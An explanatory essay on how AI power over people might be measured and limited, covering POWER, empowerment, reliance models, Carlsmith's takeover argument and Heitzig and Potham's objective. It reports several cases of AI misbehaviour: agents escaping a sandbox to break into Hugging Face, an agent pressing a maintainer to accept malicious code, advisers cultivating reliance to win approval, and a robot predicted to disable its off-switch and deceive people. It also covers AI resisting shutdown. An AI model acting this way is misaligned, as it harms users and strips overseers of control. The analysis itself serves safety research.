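Even when there are several players, POWER scores each one separately and doesn't measure power over the others. Turner explicitly left that outside the scope of the work. His example was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel can force the other to swerve, which Turner called a kind of power over other reasoners. POWER can't capture this because the formula holds the other driver's strategy fixed and varies only hers.

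But the team example suggests a way to use POWER to measure power-over. If your POWER is 0.9 when your teammates do everything you want and 0.1 when they sabotage you, together they control a difference of 0.8 in what you could achieve, and they have that power over you even if they always cooperate.

Turner later added a warning to his website's copy of the post, which names Stavrianos as the writer. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards in training act more like adjustments to how much a system learns from each example. The theorem still holds, since it needs only a way to score outcomes, but it gives less reason to expect that trained AIs will compete for POWER.

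### A human and an AI on a grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, tested whether two agents with unrelated goals would come into conflict. One agent represented a human and the other an AI. Each could stand on any square of a 3 × 3 grid, which gave 81 combinations of positions. They could share a square and pass through each other, so neither could block the other.

Harris assumed that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do, and set the policies in two stages:

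1. The human agent learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet.
2. Harris froze the human agent's policies, and the AI learned the best response to them for each of its own reward functions.

He then calculated each agent's POWER at all 81 combinations of positions. The AI's POWER was its average optimal value. The human agent's was the average value it got by keeping its old policies in a world that now contained a trained AI. This avoids having to choose among several possible equilibria, but it measures what the human agent gets if it never adapts, whereas the original measure uses the best an agent could do. People who noticed what the AI was doing might do much better.

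Harris varied how similar the agents' goals were. To get a correlation of 0.3 between their rewards, for example, he gave them identical reward functions 30 per cent of the time and unrelated ones otherwise. He then measured the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 combinations. A positive correlation means that the agents tend to have more POWER in the same situations.

| Correlation between the agents' rewards | Correlation between their POWERs |
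|---|---|
| 1 (identical goals) | 1 |
| About 0.2 | About 0 |
| 0 (unrelated goals) | About −0.5 |

When the human and AI agents had unrelated goals, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre of the grid, where it had the most options, and the AI was in a corner. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and concludes that agents whose final goals don't conflict still tend to compete over useful situations, at least in the settings he looked at.

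The agents could pass through each other, but they still competed because Harris drew a separate reward for each *combination* of positions. The human agent might therefore be rewarded for being in the centre only while the AI was in the top left corner, and an AI with other goals would be unlikely to stay there. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own square, each agent's POWER would have depended only on its own position, and the correlation across all 81 combinations would have been zero. The result therefore shows that unrelated goals lead to conflict when each agent cares about something the other controls. This condition often holds for people and AI systems, but the experiment assumed it. A follow-up, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), used a more complicated grid and let the agents interact physically.

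Harris cautions that the point at which the POWER correlation reaches zero depends heavily on how he mixed identical and unrelated goals. He also warns against using the reward correlation to measure real-world alignment, because a human and an AI could agree about most outcomes even if the AI's favourite was one of the human's worst.

When the two agents had identical goals, the human agent's POWER was 0.914 with itself in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.921 with the positions reversed. It was slightly higher in the second case because the AI had more room to act and pursued their shared goals better than the human agent did. This bears on power over people because, by this measure, a person can become more powerful by leaving everything to a capable and well-meaning AI. Barry would probably call at least some of this power luck, since the person would get those results without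 trying.

The correlation between the agents' POWERs isn't a measure of power-over either. Two farmers in the same valley both have more options in a wet year, so their POWERs would be positively correlated even if they had never met. If two people own land on opposite banks of a river that keeps changing course, one might gain land whenever the other loses it, so their POWERs would be negatively correlated even though neither controls the other.

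### When somebody else's assistant takes away options

A more recent measure comes closer to identifying what the AI is responsible for by comparing a person's power under different AI policies. Yang and colleagues study *bystanders*, people whom an AI assistant affects but doesn't serve. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. This makes it harder for other teams to meet, even if the assistant doesn't know they exist.

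They define bystander disempowerment as

(bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant),

added up over the run, with later steps counting for less. The reference could be an assistant that acts at random. Everybody else follows the same policies in both cases, so the difference is due to the assistant.

They also prove a simple condition for disempowerment. Suppose some of the assistant's actions increase its user's empowerment at the bystander's expense, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, by a total amount η, the bystander loses at least η × δ of empowerment from them. If the bystander's gains from everything else are smaller than that loss, the bystander ends up with less empowerment overall.

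To see how common this is, Yang and colleagues generated grids containing a user, a bystander, walls and boxes. They trained an assistant that could move the boxes to increase the user's empowerment. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

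These results show that an AI can take away people's options without meaning to, but the measure captures power over a person imperfectly, for two reasons. First, it compares only the policy the assistant actually follows with the reference, so an assistant that could trap the bystander but never does would score zero. Second, Yang and colleagues use *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the bystander actually behaves. If Beth tries to leave on 30 per cent of evenings, her effective empowerment is 0.88 bits with the door open and zero with it locked. If she has theatre tickets and tries to leave 90 per cent of the time, it is only 0.47 bits with the door open. If she is certain to try, it is zero either way, so locking in a person who is determined to leave wouldn't count as disempowering her. This is probably less of a problem in the grids, where the bystander's goal keeps moving.

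Both drawbacks have a natural remedy. We can use the person's full empowerment, with the maximum, and compare the AI policies that leave her with the most and the least:

An AI's control over the options of another person, B, is B's empowerment under the AI policy that maximizes it minus B's empowerment under the AI policy that minimizes it.

For an AI that controls Beth's lock, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The value doesn't depend on what she wants to do this evening or on whether the AI ever locks the door.

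### The obedient clerk and the locked door

Suppose a clerk always sets the dial where the AI tells her, though she could set it anywhere she liked. In another building, an AI controls the lock on Beth's door, and Beth doesn't know whether it is locked until she tries it. The measures give very different results:

| Measure | Obedient clerk | Beth, certain to stay in | Beth, certain to try to go out |
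|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity from the AI's action to the person's action | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Influence reward, if the AI always does the same thing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Capacity from the AI's action to what happens (where the clerk sets the dial, or where Beth ends up) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| AI's control over the person's empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| AI's control over the person's POWER | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

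The figures for POWER assume independent uniform rewards. Beth's POWER is 0.67 when she can choose between two places and 0.50 when she can't. The clerk's POWER is 0.67 whatever the AI tells her, because she can always disobey.

That last figure assumes the clerk would disobey if it suited her. If we instead froze her habit of obeying, as Harris froze the human agent's policies, her score would depend on the AI's goals. She would get 0.50 on average, the same as Beth behind a locked door, if the AI's goals were unrelated to hers, and 0.67 if the AI shared her goals. Freezing her policy counts her obedience as a loss of power only when the instructions are bad for her.

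The table is the same for a clerk who trusts the AI and one who fears it. Both follow every instruction, so the AI has 1 bit of capacity over each. A measure of what each clerk can do distinguishes them if the state includes what happens after she refuses. Suppose each clerk can turn the heater on or leave it off, and can keep her job or resign. That gives her four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. Then the AI tells both clerks to turn the heater on, and the frightened clerk will lose her job if she refuses. The trusting clerk can still reach all four outcomes, but the frightened clerk can no longer leave the heater off and keep her job. She has three outcomes left, or about 1.58 bits of empowerment.

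## Should AI safety limit what an AI can do or its power over people?

A safety team that could measure both an AI's power-to (what it can do) and its power-over (how much power it has over people) would still have to decide which to restrict. It could limit power-to by giving the AI a small budget, few tools and no network access. It could instead limit power-over, for instance by making sure that nobody follows the AI's instructions without checking them. Either limit would also prevent some of the good the AI could do.

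### Reasons to limit power-to

General capacity can become power over people. Suppose a trading AI earns a million dollars and then offers a clerk some of it to follow its instructions. If power is a disposition, the AI had power over her as soon as it could have made the offer. A safety team that tested only how she responded to ordinary instructions would have missed this power. Capping the AI's earnings would have prevented it.

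Controlling objects can also be a way of controlling opponents. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had little use for the ramps, but controlling them stopped the seekers from using them to get past the hiders' walls.

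Limits on power-to are also easier to apply, because they don't require a model of people. Attainable utility preservation kept a gridworld robot from bumping into a human without representing the human as a person. A limit on spending or computing time requires even less modeling, since whoever supplies the money and processors can refuse to supply more. Limiting power-over requires someone to list the people the AI might affect and estimate how each would respond.

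Some harms don't involve controlling anybody. An AI that ran a chemical plant badly could kill all the fish in a remote lake. We could say that the AI had power over anyone who fished there, because it changed what they could do. But almost every harm changes what somebody can do, so a limit on power-over that covered all such changes would restrict nearly as much as a limit on power-to.

### Reasons to limit power-over

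An AI that cures diseases needs a great deal of power-to. It may have to design molecules, run laboratories and plan experiments over several years. Limiting its power-to enough to make it harmless would probably stop it from finding a cure. Carlsmith thinks many valuable tasks, from running experiments to selling products, will need systems that make plans and understand the wider world. He accepts that avoiding such systems would reduce the risk but make AI much less useful.

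Carlsmith also describes a way to reduce that drawback. A company that wanted to automate its chief executive's planning could use one system to generate plans, another to predict earnings and a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical. People could do some of these jobs. No single part would have as much power-to as a complete planner, though the combination might. He thinks it plausible that companies would gradually remove the people, who would be the slowest part.

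Limiting power-over seems to address more directly what people fear, which is losing control of their own affairs. Few people object to vaccine research just because it can change the world, but many would object if the researchers' software began controlling who could leave the house. Carlsmith wants to avoid AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them, but he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. By that standard, it isn't a concern if a patient lets an AI run her insulin pump and can take back control whenever she likes.

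But useful AI systems influence people too. If an AI persuades a patient to finish antibiotics she would otherwise have stopped early, it has power over her by Dahl's definition. A rule against all such influence would forbid much good advice.

The answer depends mainly on how easily an AI can turn power-to into power over people. Suppose an AI is skilled enough to run a laboratory. If those skills let it take control of the staff whenever that suited its goals, limiting its power over them would require limiting its skills. But if it first had to take steps that the staff could notice and block, such as moving money or hiring people, they could let it keep its skills and restrict those steps instead.

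### What "power" means in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith argues for the possibility of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
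4. Some of the systems in use seek power with severe effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all six would hold, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The meaning of "power" shifts during Carlsmith's argument. He defines it in a footnote as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Read literally, that means resources, which are vehicles of power. But when he explains why an AI would want power, he writes about options. Having more of them makes it more likely that the AI can get an outcome it prefers, and he suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. This explanation is about power-to and doesn't mention people, but by the fifth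 step the argument is about what people can no longer do.

The argument's fourth step appears in both senses in the same work. In the abstract, the systems "seek power over humans", while in the main text they "seek power in unintended and high-impact ways". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the argument using the abstract's wording. The difference matters because an AI could take over thousands of servers and do enormous damage without trying to get anyone to do anything.

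Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking also include both kinds of power. An AI that makes backup copies of itself or acquires more computing power adds to what it can do. One that impersonates people, gets them to do things for it or makes them more reliant on it gains power over them. An AI that resists shutdown does both, because it keeps its own options only by taking away its operators' option to switch it off.

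The possibility of shutdown is also the best argument for moving from one sense of power to the other. Carlsmith argues that people would try to stop a powerful system with bad objectives, which would give it a reason to work against them. This is convincing for an AI that people are trying to stop, but less so for one that wants resources nobody else is using or has other goals it wouldn't sacrifice for power. Carlsmith treats the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false.

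Carlsmith worries about an AI that works to gain and keep power, not simply one that has power over people. In one of his examples, an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this harmful but no threat to humanity's whole future, because the AI isn't trying to gain or keep power. Yet it does have power over the people in town B, since it determines whether they can turn on their lights.

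If his argument is right, limiting power-to has the advantage of intervening early, because a limit on power-over might take effect only after the AI had become capable enough to get around it.

### An AI that can only give advice

Restricting an AI to answering questions, which AI safety researchers call *boxing*, seems to limit its power-to. The AI has no robot arm, bank account or network access, so it changes the world only when somebody acts on what it says. Researchers have long worried that the person reading the answers could carry out actions for the AI. Oberman models how this might happen and which safeguards would limit the harm.

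In one example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The main quantity in the model is *reliance*, written ε, which is the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes by the rule

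next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or habit-forming messages have a high η. Because of the factor 1 − ε, each message adds less as reliance ε approaches 1.

Suppose η is 0.1 in every round, reliance never fades (δ = 0), and the driver starts with none. After one round, her reliance is 0.1. The next round adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, bringing it to 0.19. After ten rounds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If δ were 0.05 instead, her reliance would level off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.67, however long she used the assistant.

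Oberman defines the person's power as what she can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. For a given goal, he holds reliance fixed and finds the plan that works best for her when the adviser sends the messages that are worst for that goal. He defines the adviser's power as the largest change it could make, compared with having no adviser, to the probabilities of what she does and where she ends up. This includes changes that ruin her plans, which count as much as improvements.

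In his simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task she values, worth 1 to her, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone, she would always do the hard task, but the adviser can direct her to the easy one. With η at 0.1 and no fading, the figures are:

| Rounds completed | Reliance, which here equals the adviser's power | Value she can guarantee per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
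| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Dahl's subtraction gives the same figure for the adviser's power. After ten rounds, she does the easy task with probability 0.65 if the adviser directs her to it and with probability zero without an adviser, so M is 0.65. Oberman points out the connection, which is that her default course is what she would "otherwise do".

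Her power doesn't depend on whether the adviser means well. If it always recommended the hard task, she would always do it, but after ten rounds she could still guarantee only 0.35, because she couldn't reliably resist different advice. Mill's wife was in a similar position, however well he treated her.

Oberman proves a general version of this result. As a person relies more on an adviser, the adviser can still bring about every outcome it could before, and the value the person can guarantee never rises, whatever her goal. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she could have done alone, a condition he calls *Echo*. Without Echo, reliance can make an adviser weaker. For example, if its goal is for her to do the hard task but the only message it can send is "do the easy one", it does better when she ignores it.

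If an AI can act only through one person, its power-to grows only as its power over that person grows. Taking away the AI's tools doesn't stop it from gaining power this way.

### When building reliance pays

Whether the adviser has an incentive to build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that the reward is the user's approval in each round, and that a more reliant user approves more of the same answer. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which leaves reliance unchanged, or a slightly less helpful one that builds it. Building reliance therefore lowers approval now but raises it a little in every later round.

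Suppose the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 now and, for a user with no reliance, raises it by 0.1 in each later round. With a discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth 0.1 × γ / (1 − γ), which equals the initial loss when γ is 0.5. Below that, the best policy is always to give the most helpful answer. At 0.55, the best policy is to build reliance for two rounds and stop when it reaches 0.19, because each further message would add less. At 0.9, it is to continue for 21 rounds, until reliance is about 0.89.

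The length of the relationship matters for the same reason. Suppose a reliance-building message adds only 0.01, γ is 0.95, the adviser still loses 0.1 by sending the message, and reliance returns to zero after every session. In a 15-round session, building reliance in the first round gains about 0.097 over the remaining rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss. So the adviser that earns the most approval builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

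In a sixteen-round session, only a message sent in the first round has time to gain the adviser more than it loses by sending it, so the adviser builds reliance once, to just 0.01. If reliance never reset to zero, the same adviser would keep building it for 64 rounds, until it reached about 0.47.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast reliance grows. If a message could add as much as 0.1 to reliance instead of 0.01, building reliance would be worthwhile in any session longer than two rounds. Oberman chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so a company can't use them to decide how long its chatbot's sessions should be.

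### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman separates two kinds of loss. *Displacement* is what the person has lost because the adviser has already steered her into a worse situation. The *loss of guarantee* is how much less she can secure from her present situation than she could without the adviser. He then subtracts a credit for any good the adviser does her compared with the worst case, so a helpful adviser can bring the total to zero.

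| Safeguard | Loss of guarantee | Incentive to build reliance | Past steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the adviser's influence once, at launch | No useful limit | Remains | Not undone |
| A cap on reliance that the conversation can't change | Limited | Remains if there is room below the cap | Not undone |
| Returning reliance to zero after each session | Not limited in general | Disappears if sessions are short enough | Not undone |

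The launch check fails because the conversation later changes the quantity it measures. The adviser passes the check if the user ignores it on the first day. Each later message also passes a test of whether it moves her further than her current reliance on the adviser allows, because no message can do that.

A cap works better, though the guaranteed protection can be weak. If reliance can't exceed a cap c, the loss of guarantee is at most c / (1 − γ)². With a cap of 0.05 and γ at 0.9, this bound is 5, half the largest possible total value. A cap also can't reverse what has already happened. Suppose an adviser tells a user every week to sell her house, and each week she has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that she still owns it is 35 per cent after ten weeks and below 1 per cent after fifty.

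Short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance to gain approval, but they don't restrain an adviser that builds it for some other reason. With η at 0.1, reliance could reach 0.77 by the last round of a fifteen-round session.

For AI advisers, these results favour limiting power over people directly. Taking away the AI's tools doesn't stop people from relying on it more, while a cap on its power over them limits how often it can determine what they do. But the cap also limits good influence. If a diagnostic AI were nearly always right, a doctor who could follow it in only one case in ten would lose most of the benefit.

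That loss may be smaller than it looks, because Oberman's model omits a common way of using advice. The person in the model either obeys the message or does what she would have done anyway. She never uses it to form a new plan, for example by inferring from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. A doctor who checks the AI's reasoning before agreeing with it also does more than obey, so a cap on unchecked obedience needn't stop her from using its advice. But an AI could also mislead her through the reasoning she checks, and the model's results don't cover that case.

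The model leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of her own skills through disuse, which shorter sessions wouldn't restore. It also uses one number for reliance, although a driver might trust an assistant about roads but not restaurants. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap may themselves rely on AI advice, in which case the AI might influence the cap.

### What people let Claude decide

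In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. One language model screened out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. Where its ratings were compared with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level.

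The researchers checked whether a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead her to leave moral judgements to the AI, or lead her to let it make decisions that ought to express her own values. They mainly rated the potential for these distortions, because a transcript seldom shows a user's real values or what she did next. They counted a distortion as actual if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as regret about following the AI's advice.

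| What the researchers rated | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the AI. Even low rates can involve many people. If there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent of them would be 76,000.

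In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send, and the AI supplied the exact words, emojis and timing across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who sent messages the AI had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A limit on power-to wouldn't help much here, because an AI too limited to write a text message would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot.

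In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval but doesn't establish it, because nobody compared how more and less reliant users rated the same answer. The share of rated conversations with such potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

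These rates don't measure how much power Claude has over its users. Sharma and colleagues say their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". In their example, someone who lets an AI write her public comment on a development project may send views that aren't hers, though she could have written her own. The study could also miss a user who would do anything Claude suggested but asked only for help with a spreadsheet. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that the AI has little power over people, just as Marta's defeats among hostile colleagues were weak evidence that her vote had no power.

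### A break-in and a refused request

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent it was testing had pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) implies that the OpenAI agents exploited weaknesses in their sandbox, so a stronger sandbox, which is a limit on power-to, might have prevented the break-in. A limit on the agents' influence over people's actions wouldn't have covered the break-in, because it affected machines and needn't have involved getting anyone to do anything. A wider limit that included effects on what people *can* do might have applied if the break-in took away the staff's control of their own systems.

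The agent in AISI's test was trying to get a person to do something, so a limit on power-over would cover the attempt directly. But it would be hard to get the agent to apply that limit itself. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If an AI mistakes a person for part of a test, a rule about how it treats people may not restrain it.

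According to SC Media, AISI deliberately gave the agent internet access for the test. Cutting off that access would have kept the agent from reaching the maintainer, whether or not it recognised the maintainer as a person. But it would also have kept an agent with a harmless task from sending the maintainer a useful bug report.

The agent may still have had power over people in the maintainer's position, even though this maintainer refused. One case is too few to estimate how often such pressure would succeed, and a busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code. SC Media reports that this maintainer also had help from a student, who examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Limiting the AI wouldn't by itself give anyone such a warning or the freedom to refuse.

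## Protecting human power instead of limiting the AI

A safety team could also measure people's power to achieve things and require the AI to preserve or increase it, without limiting the AI's own power. The AI could then be very capable, and could even influence people a good deal, as long as they could still achieve as much as before.

One reason to consider protecting human power is that limits on each AI might miss the slow loss of human control that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes. Suppose a hospital gives its rota to one program, its purchasing to another and its admissions to a third. None of the programs is especially capable or has much power over anyone, but the staff may no longer be able to change how the hospital runs. Measuring what the staff can still get done would show this loss directly.

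The early proposals used empowerment, the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues added the user's empowerment to an assistant's reward. Channel capacity is hard to compute, so they used a simpler substitute, which Heitzig and Potham describe as the variance of the final states that random actions lead to. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained a program to estimate how much a person's actions influence later states, a method that works in larger environments.

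These assistants don't have to guess what the user wants. For example, a robot that clears the boxes from every exit helps her whichever exit she prefers. But an assistant that maximised her empowerment would still choose the board of seven useless switches over letting her reach her goals.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure based on goals, and they revised the theory in 2026. They drew on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they can do.

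Heitzig and Potham's robot, which stands for any AI system, needs a model of the world, a list of goals a person might have, and a model of how she would act given each goal. It doesn't try to find out which goal she has, because they think people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the heater is on. A person's *capability* for goal g in state s is

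C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

If the world reaches a final state where the goal does not hold, capability is 0. The average assumes that she acts as she would if she had this goal, that other people act as they would on average across their possible goals, and that the robot follows its actual policy. Capability is therefore the probability that she would attain the goal, reduced a little for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.99³ ≈ 0.97.

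Individual human power combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions they think any such measure should meet. Adding an unattainable goal to the list shouldn't change the score. Power in two unconnected situations should add up, which is why the formula has a logarithm. Shifting capability from a goal the person is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain should raise the score, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, and they suggest 2.

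With that exponent, and ignoring delay, the scores in some simple cases are:

| What the person can choose | Sum of squared capabilities | Individual human power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Either of two coin tosses, covering four outcomes between them | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Nothing, because one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
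| Nothing, because chance picks one of four outcomes | 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 | −2 bits | 0 bits |

The two coin tosses show the effect of the exponent. The person can decide which pair of outcomes is possible, so her empowerment is 1 bit, but she can't count on getting any particular outcome. With an exponent of 1, she would also have 1 bit of individual human power.

It seems odd that she scores no higher than somebody with no choice, since she can rule out two of the four outcomes, which could matter a great deal if one of them is death. The formula scores reliability and choice together, so uncertainty can cancel out real influence. Heitzig and Potham picked 2 mainly because it makes the score for pure chance over k outcomes, −log₂ k, as far below zero as the score for complete control is above it.

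The score also depends on which goals are listed. If three of them will come true whatever she does, they add 3 to the sum, and she gets at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for what Barry would call luck. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list can distort the score and suggest treating each possible state as one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could manipulate the choice of list.

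Unlike empowerment, the measure allows for people making mistakes. Consider a diner who is ten times as likely to order the dish she wants as any particular other dish on the menu:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance that she gets the dish she wants | Individual human power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 bits |
| 4 | 77% | 1.24 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits |
| 30 | 26% | 0.98 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits |

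A robot trying to raise her score would offer about nine dishes. One trying to raise her empowerment would keep adding more.

### Sharing power among people

If a robot simply added up everyone's bits, it could make one person powerful at everybody else's expense. Heitzig and Potham instead define the aggregate power of a population as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s)), summed over people.

The number ξ sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, three ways of dividing four bits between two people score as follows:

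| Ada's power | Beth's power | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If Ada and Beth have 1 bit each, the sum inside the logarithm is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Beth drops to 0 bits, her term becomes 1 and Ada's is still above zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and the aggregate is lower than before, no matter how powerful Ada becomes.

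This protection weakens when several people gain. Suppose three people have 1 bit each and the robot raises two of them to 3 bits by taking away the last choice of the third, Beth. The sum falls from 1.5 to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the aggregate rises. The 2026 paper shows that, in general, if k other people start at 1 bit each, no gains to them can make up for the loss of Beth's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against the combined gains of a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

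The formula gives strange results when the population changes. Each person adds a positive term to a sum, and the aggregate falls as that sum grows, so every birth lowers the aggregate, however powerful the child will be. An analyst would also have to keep counting the dead, since dropping them from the sum would raise the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham expect large populations to raise problems about population ethics and who counts as human.

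A further formula combines the aggregate over time. It gives later moments less weight and scores steady, predictable power higher than power that fluctuates. The robot is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term scores, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice them.

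They also describe a more modest use, in which the robot helps whoever is in charge of it but may take an action only if aggregate human power is not expected to fall in the long run. This fits the idea of *protecting* power better than having the robot raise it. But the rule might leave the robot with no permitted action. If a flood is about to reduce everyone's options whatever the robot does, even the best rescue plan would break the rule.

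### What the robot would do

Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. Suppose a person has to choose between two irreversible actions and presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.99, a robot that acts at once gives her a capability of 0.891 for either action. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her answers differ, her capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the robot would ask once and then obey.

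Heitzig and Potham also prove, in a simple model, that the robot would do well to commit in advance to how it will react. People can attain more goals if they know its reactions, so it would label its buttons and keep to the labels. It would usually divide money equally between two people.

The robot's response to being switched off is more worrying. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 while it is paused. A pause button gives her one more choice, which adds 1 bit, but she loses 10 bits in each step the robot is paused. The robot leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. It would disable a *destroy* button unless it thought she was very unlikely to press it, because pressing it would end the robot's help permanently.

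By this measure, protecting a person's power can mean taking away her power over the AI. The calculation relies on the robot's own estimate of its usefulness, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness would withhold the pause button from the people with the most reason to press it.

Heitzig and Potham suspect that the robot might also deceive people about one another. For example, suppose two farmers share a well, and each will limit his use only if he expects the other to. The robot could falsely tell each farmer that the other had promised to use less, and both would then have water. The robot could also become more powerful than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. These predictions come from informal argument, not proofs or experiments.

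The only simulation of the objective is small. Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated person in a grid, with a locked door between the person and part of the grid. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach a square beyond the door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about the person's goal. The simulation couldn't test the formula for sharing power because it had only one person, and that person had no reason to pause the robot.

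The 2026 paper leaves new simulations of the robot to a companion paper. Its authors call for independent attempts to break the approach, and warn that errors in the robot's model of people could amount to "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that overestimated how well a nurse understood its new ordering system would credit her with power she didn't have.

### A vending machine that always gives the wrong drink

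A high empowerment score doesn't guarantee that a person can attain her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how the two are related through a quantity they call *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the run of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who saw what happened would learn about what she was after. They prove that

floor from individual human power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that her actions convey ≤ empowerment.

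The proof has three parts:

1. If she would usually attain whichever goal she had, an observer could guess her goal by checking which one came true. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the observer's success rate into a minimum number of bits. This is the floor, and it rises with individual human power.
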